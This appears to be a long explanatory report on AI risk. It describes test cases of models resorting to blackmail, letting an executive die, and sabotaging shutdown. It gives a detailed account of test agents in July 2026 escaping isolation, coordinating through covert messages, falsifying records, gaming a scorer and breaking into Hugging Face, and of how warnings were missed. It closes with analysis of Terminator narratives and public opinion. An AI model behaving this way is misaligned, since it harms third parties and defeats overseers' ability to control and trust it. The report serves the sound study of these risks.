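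Anthropic also varied whether the model faced replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with the goal it had given the model. With neither the threat of replacement nor the goal conflict, the models behaved harmlessly with one exception, according to *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Access to embarrassing emails therefore does not explain the blackmail by itself. The article also quotes the reasoning that Grok 3 Beta wrote before acting, in which it called blackmail "risky and unethical" but recommended it anyway.

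In another scenario, the executive who planned to replace the model was in mortal danger, and the model could let him die. Fortune (2025) reported that most models took actions that led to his death when they faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict with their goal. Anthropic acknowledged that this scenario was extremely contrived. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

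### Whether the tests were too contrived

The critics have a strong case against the percentages. Anthropic's researchers put a secret, a deadline and a person to threaten into the same inbox and left the model few ordinary ways to object. A model trained on thousands of thrillers can predict that blackmail comes next in such a story. Because the scenario was built to produce blackmail, the 96% rate is almost no evidence of how often an email assistant would blackmail somebody in a real office.

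Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised this kind of research more broadly in 2025. They compared it to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into chimpanzees' behaviour. A commenter on Palisade's work similarly objected that the word "sabotage" implies malice, and asked why Palisade had not called the behaviour a bug. One of Palisade's researchers replied that software can malfunction in many ways, but few involve disabling a shutdown mechanism without being told to.

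Anthropic has some evidence against the explanation that its models were merely completing a story. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If the model had been playing a villain in what it took to be fiction, it should have chosen blackmail more often when it wrote that the situation was a test. The comparison is not conclusive, because what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what determines its behaviour. But it casts doubt on good test results, since a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer in tests than it is.

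These contrived tests showed that the behaviour is possible, but they could not show whether it would ever occur in circumstances that nobody had arranged to produce it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must turn a particular flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had put each agent in an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. Each agent had instructions to use only its assigned flaw.

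OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one at Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

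OpenAI reported in its technical report of 26 August that, between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands inside Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level control of parts of them, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation.

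The attack began with tasks that no model had ever solved. ExploitGym had 198 of these among its 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. They made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An agent given an impossible task and a lot of computing time kept looking for another way to pass.

OpenAI and the outside investigators both describe agents trying to pass a test, but they differ slightly on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think most of them wanted information about the program that would score their work, so that they could deceive it. They used software to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The software found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' past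 attempts in 89, but the investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate, told readers of his company's account that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

The agents had also misunderstood the test. Within hours they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task, but they had read that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never set up that check, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, hundreds of agents attacked a company because they believed the check existed. Like the general-purpose chatbot in the ship case, they were very capable in some respects and badly mistaken in others, but they had far more freedom to act on their mistake.

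Agents frequently wrote that Hugging Face was outside the task, so ignorance of the rules does not explain the attack itself. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and took no part. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, even though the agents were then attacking the company that hosted the data. Investigators searched for agents that had considered alerting a person and found only three to six, none of which did so.

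Some of the agents' behaviour fits the theory of instrumental goals well. They acquired access and tools that might help with many tasks, often without a clear idea of how. But several agents risked or deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer. One agreed to do so at the urging of other agents, even though it had a large remaining budget. A system that valued its own survival above all would not have agreed. If these agents were protecting anything over the long run, it was the group's project, which continued when individual agents stopped.

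### How OpenAI missed it

The first signs came two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in training got stuck on a task that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible and tried to get outside its environment. Other agents soon began leaving one another notes, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test.

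On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded a shared service. The next day, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents had not grasped the importance of the agents' messages to one another. By the following evening, a new group of agents had built another message system.

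Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, while investigating separate activity by agents inside its network. It stopped the tests and reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models by 23 July. Six days later it found another version still running and shut that down too.

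Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company accepted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also traced part of the problem to training, which sometimes rewarded agents for finding unintended shortcuts. In one of the training runs behind the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding system became more common as training went on. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company regarded the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

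OpenAI's main reassurance is that customers use its models under different conditions. After the attack, it measured how often a model would compromise outside systems during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. It also found that a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These findings are plausible, but OpenAI produced them itself, called some of them preliminary, and has a commercial interest in the results.

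The outside investigation was more independent, but the investigators acknowledge its limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 unredacted transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, though most appeared to lack a small part of the agent's activity. OpenAI restricted the dates they could examine to 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so they did not review the earlier incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. Because they had far too much material to read, they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*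 wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial freedom that air-crash investigators have.

Still, the central facts have support beyond OpenAI's own account. Hugging Face found the intrusion from its side, and credentials that OpenAI recovered from the agents matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

### Breaches by Anthropic's models

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during security tests dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, the tests were misconfigured, and Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

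These breaches are harder to interpret than the attack on Hugging Face. If testers order a model to attack a practice target and accidentally leave a real company within reach, the model may break into that company while following its instructions as well as it can. That would be the same kind of error that killed the Tornado's crew in 2003, when an operator had set the system up badly and it attacked the wrong target. The model would be disobeying only if it recognised that the target was real and carried on.

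METR has argued that companies should systematically record cases of AI systems going against instructions and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. These incidents don't show how often such behavior occurs, but they make it unlikely that one company's training methods explain them all.

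### Comparison with the conditions for loss of control

An AI system that people could not bring back under control would need a general ability to overcome obstacles, persistence in its aims, and resistance to correction. The result would also have to be irreversible, or at least extremely hard to reverse. None of the cases meets all of these conditions, though different cases lack different ones.

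| Case | General ability | Persistence | Resistance to correction | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's shutdown trials | Limited | For the length of a short task | Yes, against an automatic shutdown | No |
| Anthropic's blackmail scenarios | Moderate | Within one scenario | Yes, against fictional people | No, since nothing real was at stake |
| Attack on Hugging Face | High in computing, with serious misjudgements | Several days, across many agents | Partial | No |
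| Breaches by Anthropic's models | High in computing | Not established | None reported | None reported |

The attack on Hugging Face came closest to an uprising scenario in the abilities involved. In 2025, Palisade's reassurance had rested on models being unable to carry out long plans. A year later, agents were dividing up work, handing unfinished projects to successors and finding previously unknown software flaws. Palisade's reassurance therefore no longer holds, at least for work on computer networks.

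When one agent ran out of time, another with a similar task picked up its notes, so the activity continued without any single agent pursuing a goal for months. The theory's usual examples do not prepare people for this kind of persistence. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of a service inside OpenAI. Switching off one agent, or even one model, was therefore not enough to end the activity.

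Resistance to correction is the most difficult condition to judge. The agents worked around automatic restrictions and tried to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained some successful falsification, apparently all in small tests. The agents were almost always trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive people. When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, some of the remaining agents noticed, told the others or waited for the service to return. No one has reported that they tried to stop OpenAI from shutting them down.

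That is mildly encouraging, but the agents had little human correction to resist. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI made the one substantial correction in early July, when it removed the agents' access and erased their messages, but new agents restored both within days. The correction failed from OpenAI's point of view, though the agents may not have been resisting anyone, since most of them did not exist when OpenAI made it.

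OpenAI could end the episode because the models ran on its own computers. The agents had commands running on other companies' machines, but those commands depended on a model that OpenAI could switch off. OpenAI could not have stopped an agent this way if the agent had copied its own model elsewhere and kept it running. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that agents tested in May 2025 could copy a model out of a weakly protected system but could not reliably keep the copy running. Those agents were much less capable than the ones of July 2026, so the finding now offers little reassurance.

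The *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition of loss of control requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The attack did not meet this definition because people recovered control fairly easily once they realised they had lost it, although that took them about two weeks.

### What this means for military systems

AI systems have knowingly gone beyond their instructions, worked with others to get around their restrictions and damaged a third party, which defence analysts who dismiss loss of control as fiction can no longer deny. However, all of these cases occurred in laboratory tests, in training or on company networks, and none involved a weapon. Neither the software that steers a Ukrainian drone through jamming nor a Patriot battery can communicate with others like it about how to pass a test.

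The cases bear more directly on the military cyber agents that Dubber and Lazar described in 2025. In July 2026, agents carried out the stage of an attack that Dubber and Lazar had called the weakest link, acting inside Hugging Face's network for two days without human direction. The agents did not find what they were looking for during the dates the investigators covered, so the attack is better evidence that such agents can do damage than that they can complete a mission.

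OpenAI's reassurance about its customers is also weaker for a military customer. A company that uses a model to write software will normally leave the safeguards on, but a military unit that wants an agent for offensive operations would probably have to remove some of the safeguards OpenAI had removed, for much the same reason. The unit would also value persistence, which OpenAI had trained into the research model.

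In war, AI agents would be given impossible tasks. For example, a commander might order an agent to disable an air-defence network that turns out to have no outside connection. A persistent agent could then look for a way in through a hospital or a telephone company in a neutral country, and its own side might learn about it from the victim, as OpenAI nearly did.

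## Whether robot-uprising stories distort judgements of AI risk

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to pass a test. They had no bodies and, judging by their written reasoning, no grudge against anyone. People who knew rogue AI only from *The Terminator* might have seen no connection between the film and the attack, or might have dismissed the first reports because they sounded too much like the film.

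Robot-uprising stories could therefore distort judgement in at least three ways. They could make people fear the wrong mechanism, so that they watch for angry robots instead of checking what an AI agent has permission to do. They could make people overrate the danger, because vivid scenes are easy to remember and people tend to think that what they remember easily is likely. Or they could make people dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. Critics of the films usually worry that people will overrate the danger, while some of the people most worried about AI complain that it gets dismissed.

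### The films and the arguments, feature by feature

In *Terminator 2*, the war begins when Skynet, the military network that attacks humanity, becomes "self aware". Consciousness is the turning point in many such stories, but the arguments for AI risk don't depend on it. Whether machines can be conscious matters for how people should treat them, but it has little bearing on whether people can stop them. If blocking its off switch helps a delivery program do its job better, it helps whether or not the program feels anything.

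People who write about AI risk like to mock the robots' hatred of humans in uprising stories. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that work on AI risk had suffered from films in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that smarter-than-human AI could kill everyone, complained in 2018 about journalists who illustrate every article with a picture of the Terminator.

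skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes both complaints and replies that Skynet doesn't hate anyone, citing dialogue from the *Terminator* films. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the second, Skynet fights back when its operators panic and try to shut it down. This looks a lot like avoiding shutdown as an instrumental goal. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is an even better match, because it turns on the crew when they discuss disconnecting it, which it thinks would endanger the mission. skluug concedes that machines in other stories do hate people, and mentions the speech in *The Matrix* that likens humanity to a plague.

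skluug is right about Skynet's motive, though the fit isn't perfect. HAL protects itself so that it can finish something else, but the Terminator films never make clear what else Skynet wants.

Films give rogue AI a human-shaped body because they need actors. A rogue system of the kind the arguments describe would be software running on other people's computers, acting through money, stolen accounts and people it had deceived. In the Terminator films, Skynet does most of its killing with nuclear missiles, but the audience mostly sees the humanoid robot played by Arnold Schwarzenegger. The human-shaped body also misleads people about ordinary autonomous weapons. Intagliata's *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?* quotes the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who said he was "not talking about Terminator" but about much simpler technologies, many of them already in development.

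In the *Terminator* films, Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and turns on its makers on 29 August. Researchers disagree about whether such a sudden takeover is realistic. skluug considers *The Terminator* fairly faithful to the scenario associated with Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, in which a single system quickly becomes capable enough to endanger everyone. Others expect people to lose control more gradually, as they come to depend on systems that then fail them. Dylan Matthews of Vox, citing the AI researcher Paul Christiano, argued that an AI disaster would be "creepier" than the film. According to skluug, Matthews took Christiano's talk of AI systems seeking "influence" to mean persuasion, but Christiano later explained that he had meant power in general, with control of the military as a central example, so his scenario shares that feature with the film.

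Finally, humans can win the war in the films, which makes the danger look smaller than the arguments do. As skluug notes, the two sides are fairly evenly matched and the machines never do anything very clever. If a system outperformed the best military planners, a ragged resistance would be unlikely to hold out for years. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, even though this may be much more probable than a victory over robot warriors. Yudkowsky quotes this passage in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

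After watching a robot-uprising film, a viewer could therefore understand fairly well why a machine might resist shutdown but misjudge what it would do next.

### Stories as evidence

Yudkowsky published that essay in October 2007. It concerns people who would never call a film a prophecy but who reason from it anyway.

His main argument is that a novelist has to choose one outcome, down to the colour of a character's earrings, whereas a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes and admit to not knowing. Every added detail makes the whole story less likely. As a made-up example, if a plot depends on ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. A short label such as "the Terminator scenario" makes all those details look like a single claim.

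He also argues that people who start from a film skip most of the work, which is finding the right possibilities to consider. He measures this work in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Picking out one scenario from 2^100 equally likely ones takes 100 bits. The first 98 reduce the candidates to four, and two more identify the right one. Someone who opens a discussion by asking whether AI will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has singled out one scenario without the 98 bits needed to justify doing so. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, and the argument doesn't depend on it.

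*The Terminator* influences discussions of AI even though nobody believes it. In Yudkowsky's words, it is "not believed, but it is available". When one person proposes building a very smart AI, another asks whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in the film, as if the war had really happened on another planet. Yudkowsky admits to a similar mistake. During a discussion of brain-computer interfaces, somebody cited an unimpressive character from a Vernor Vinge novel. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character was fictional.

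The logical part of the essay is right. A screenwriter's decision to include a nuclear war is evidence about what makes a good film, not about what AI will do. But the rule against treating fiction as evidence also forbids concluding that machines will stay under control because the best-known story about losing control of them involves a time-travelling cyborg. skluug comes close to breaking the same rule by claiming that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because AI might really do so. People also write many stories about vampires, which don't exist, so the popularity of stories about a threat doesn't show that the threat is real.

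The psychological part of Yudkowsky's argument is weaker, because he gives no data on what films do to their viewers and relies on experiments in which a glimpse of a word supposedly changed people's judgements. Since 2007, other laboratories have repeated many well-known experiments of this sort and failed to get the same results. Fiction can also help people think of possibilities, as long as someone then argues for those possibilities separately. Even Reynolds, who criticises Terminator talk in the Pentagon, accepts that invented scenarios can help analysts break out of fixed ways of thinking.

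### The drone that killed its operator

On 24 May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to HuffPost Greece and Gizmodo Australia, he described a simulation that went roughly like this:

1. An AI-controlled drone had to find enemy anti-aircraft missiles, and a human operator had to approve each strike.
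2. The drone earned points for destroying missiles, but the operator sometimes told it not to.
3. The drone killed the operator, who was keeping it from its objective.
4. Its trainers taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator.
5. It destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop it.

Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* recounts that the society put the story in its conference report under the heading "Is Skynet here already?". Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* presented the simulation as a test that had taken place. Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator* says that both specialist and mass media raised the alarm because the story seemed to confirm the predictions of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*.

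There had been no such simulation. The Air Force denied it on the evening of Thursday 1 June, and the society announced the next day that Hamilton had retracted his comments, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*. He said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he added, though he still considered the outcome plausible. Hamilton blamed himself, whereas the Air Force's spokeswoman suggested that people had taken his remarks out of context. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* has a corrected headline, but its web address still contains the original claim.

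There was reason to doubt the story even before it was denied, because a simulated drone can attack only what its programmers have put in the simulation. For the story to be true, someone would have had to include the operator and the tower as things the drone could destroy, and let it keep collecting points after destroying them. That is possible but odd, and a reporter who didn't have a film in mind might have asked why anyone would build the simulation that way.

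One case can't prove that the story spread because of the film. Hamilton was a senior officer whose job made him a credible source, a respected society had published his account, and the details were precise. A false story about fuel supplies might have spread with those advantages too. In 2026, errors about the Chinese ship multiplied from one outlet to the next, although that story didn't involve robots. But the familiar plot must at least have saved time, because a headline writer could convey the whole story with the word "Skynet".

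Hamilton's story led people to overrate the danger when they took it as a report of a real event, but it illustrated the problem quite well. Its drone has the same incentive as the delivery program, and the drone's attack on the tower shows how penalizing one route to a goal leaves other routes open. Some readers who saw the retraction may have dismissed the idea itself as nonsense, but nobody appears to have measured this.

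### Whether the words "killer robots" frighten people

Critics of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots have long accused it of exploiting robot-uprising films. When the United Nations held its first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, the roboticist Ronald Arkin complained of "pathos" and "hype", according to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations. The critics could point to plenty of press coverage. Good Authority's *The Skynet Factor* lists a *Wall Street Journal* headline about "Judgment Day", illustrated with a still from *RoboCop*, and a Reuters report with a picture from *The Terminator*.

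Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who studied the campaign, wrote in Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013) that journalists and independent bloggers produced most of the science-fiction imagery that critics blamed on the campaigning organisations. The Irish Times' *'Killer robots' are not science fiction* explains that the campaign wanted meaningful human control over weapons and was not trying to prevent the rise of RoboCop.

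Carpenter also tested whether the label frightened people. In an early survey, public support for a ban campaign was the same whether the question used the campaign's name or referred to a campaign against "fully autonomous weapons". Carpenter concluded that the organisations were channelling an existing fear rather than creating one.

She and her colleague Kevin Young then ran a survey experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, which they summarise in an article for Good Authority. They asked people about autonomous weapons, sometimes calling them "killer robots", and which hit films and franchises they had seen from a list. Half the sample answered the film questions first, to get them thinking about science fiction before the weapons questions. Neither the label nor the order of the questions made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction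 were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first, but this held only for the most devoted viewers.

The phrase "killer robots" did not change opinion, which is fairly damaging to the charge of scaremongering because surveys of this kind can detect the effects of wording. Michael Horowitz, for example, found that support for autonomous weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary, as he explains in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016).

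A null result from 1,000 people doesn't rule out a modest effect. With about 500 people in each half and a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, researchers would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of six percentage points. And if the label alarmed some people but made others dismiss the risk, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

A more basic limit is that everyone in the sample lived in a country where *The Terminator* had been famous for decades. The experiment can therefore measure only the effect of being reminded of the films, not any effect they had already had. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre wondering whether anyone would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films. A survey could answer that only if it included people who had never heard of them.

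The finding about devoted viewers is also hard to interpret because Young and Carpenter could randomise the order of the questions but not how many films people had watched. Science fiction may make people wary of armed machines, or people who are already uneasy about machines may enjoy films about them. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their opposition in their own words. They gave moral and tactical reasons instead, though people don't always know where their opinions came from.

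### What students in Budapest pictured

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, looked more closely at which ideas people take from the films. They interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22 and 30 in 2024–25, after ChatGPT had appeared. None studied science or engineering or worked in IT. The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected to happen.

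The students described bad futures easily, often taking them straight from films. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said that it had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it. One student felt influenced by *The Terminator* without ever having seen it. The good futures were mostly vague or modest, and a typical one had a robot that does the cooking and washing-up.

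Hardly any of the students treated the films as forecasts. Two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. The most common view was that it enormously exaggerates real problems. Students tended to place the worst futures 100 or 200 years away. In the later interviews they relied less on films and more on their own experience of AI tools, and they talked more about misinformation and lost jobs.

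These interviews are the best evidence so far that films shape how people think AI could go wrong. The students mostly imagined sentient machines, uprisings and collapsing civilisations, although the arguments for AI risk depend least on sentience and open warfare. But the interviewers had asked for the worst future the students could picture, and a student could describe the Matrix without fearing it. There was also no comparison group, so the interviews can't separate the effect of films from that of news reports and jokes that use the same images. Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that 60 students in one city cannot represent the public. Young, educated people may be less afraid of AI than others.

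Expecting disaster to be a century or two away may also be a distortion. It lets people agree that a danger is real and do nothing about it. Whether the expectation is wrong depends on when capable enough systems will arrive, which the students could not know.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, which criticises the editorial, notes that the existential risks had recently been discussed at the White House and 10 Downing Street. Some researchers share *Nature*'s worry. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* observed that vivid pictures of a rogue AGI are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make rogue AGI the greatest risk.

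Some fear that dramatic dangers take attention away from practical ones, which is also the defence analysts' complaint about Terminator talk. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this concern in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, on 1 February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, on 21 May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, included 4,800 Americans.

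Participants in three of the four groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

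If the distraction hypothesis were true, people who had read about extinction should have given lower ratings to the immediate harms. These are the effects of the extinction headlines:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
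| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, three or four would fall below 0.05 by luck even if none of the effects were real.

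Only one of the seven results for immediate harm is negative. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. This result narrowly missed the threshold after adjustment and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing both immediate and existential harms. Across the groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and AI more capable of causing them.

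Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading of mixed results. However, their experiments used news headlines, and any effect these had occurred within a single sitting. A film lasts two hours and may stay with a viewer for years.

Rating scales also make distraction harder to detect, because a person can raise the rating for extinction without lowering the one for bias. A parliamentary committee with two days for hearings on AI has to choose which risks to cover, and critics such as the editors of *Nature* were worried about choices of that kind. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

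### Which distortion researchers have tested

Of the possible distortions, researchers have come closest to testing whether people overrate the risk. Young and Carpenter found that wording reminiscent of films did not raise opposition to autonomous weapons in general. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability for existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That increase doesn't prove overrating, because nobody knows the correct rating. If people's ratings had been too low beforehand, the headlines made them more accurate.

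No experiment has tested whether the stories make people fear the wrong mechanism, so the evidence consists mainly of interviews like those in Budapest. The possibility that the stories lead people to dismiss real risks has received the least attention, although people worried about loss of control complain about it most. A few of the Budapest students found the films so relentlessly negative that they became more positive about AI in response, which Vicsek and Pinter call a "boomerang effect". They infer that people may dismiss real concerns because those concerns resemble film plots, which is reasonable but based on only a handful of people.

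Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, offer some indirect evidence that these stories distort judgements of AI risk. They tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children mobilised them most. They argue that stories of killer robots and heroic rescues have led audiences to associate an AI takeover with superhero villains. But they also suggest that people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Their test cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, which would be surprising if most people dismissed the idea as a film plot. And because they were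 looking for messages that would win public support for regulation, their results are better evidence of which messages work in a campaign than of what people believe.

Researchers could test this simply and directly by giving all participants the same account of the attack on Hugging Face, adding a comparison with *The Terminator* for a random half, and asking both halves how credible and how serious the account sounded. Piper and Yudkowsky would be right to avoid the comparison if it lowered the ratings, while skluug's advice to embrace the film would look better if it raised them, at least as a way of getting attention.

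### What officials do with the films

Surveys measure people's attitudes, not what governments decide. A defence ministry may ignore voters' fears, and a few people who were never surveyed may decide what it buys.

The best-documented case of a film influencing such people dates from June 1983, when President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager gets into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. Vessey looked into it and told him a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. Reagan got the idea from a story, but he then asked for evidence, which is the step that Yudkowsky accuses people of skipping.

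More recent officials have mostly used films to support views they already held. Reynolds describes Lieutenant General John Shanahan telling Congress that AI remains "science fiction" to people who have not had the chance to use it. He wanted them to believe that it was real. When Robert Work asked about competitors who "go to Terminators", he encouraged listeners to imagine an enemy with such machines and an America without them, which is an argument for buying faster. Reynolds thinks this kind of language hides mundane uses of AI and raises unrealistic expectations.

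He shows that officials talk this way, but not that the talk changed a decision. Work's record suggests that it did not stop him from seeing mundane uses of AI. In April 2017 he set up Project Maven, whose first job was to sort through drone video. If Terminator talk hides anything, it is probably from the public and legislators, who see less of what the Pentagon buys.

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter studied the other side of the debate, interviewing leading figures in the movement against autonomous weapons and taking part in its main events. She was interested in how films help to shape what an issue means to the people who work on it, more than in whether films directly cause policies. She had already noticed that film jokes can act as a "lubricant" in a small community of experts who disagree about matters of life and death. Her example was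 a satirical Terminator video that Tom Malinowski, a former Washington director of Human Rights Watch, had contributed to a dispute among lawyers. Methods like hers are good for learning how such a community talks, but they can't establish whether governments would have negotiated differently without the jokes.

In March 2026, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, criticised US military use of AI and warned that a dystopia like the one in *The Terminator* "could one day come true" (Dawn, 2026). He blamed unrestricted military use of AI, its use to violate other countries' sovereignty, its excessive influence on decisions in war, and algorithms with power over life and death. Most of these are practical dangers of the kind defence analysts worry about, and none requires a machine that rebels. He called the possible result "technological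 runaway", which is closer to loss of control. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* reports that he also wanted weapons to remain under human control and the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI.

Jiang had an obvious interest in making American military AI sound frightening, so his statement is weak evidence that the film influenced Chinese policy. It does show that the Terminator image can support opposing arguments. Work had invoked the prospect of a rival's Terminators to argue that the United States should worry about falling behind, while Jiang invoked American ones to argue that it should hold back.

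## How soon forecasters expect smarter-than-human systems

The Budapest students who placed the worst futures with AI a century or two away were guessing. AI researchers, experienced forecasters and the companies that build AI mostly give earlier dates, ranging from 2027 to the end of the century. Much of the spread arises because they are answering different questions. Most forecast an earlier milestone, such as AGI or the automation of programming, rather than superintelligence itself, and how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence is debated separately.

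### Surveys, platforms and trend lines

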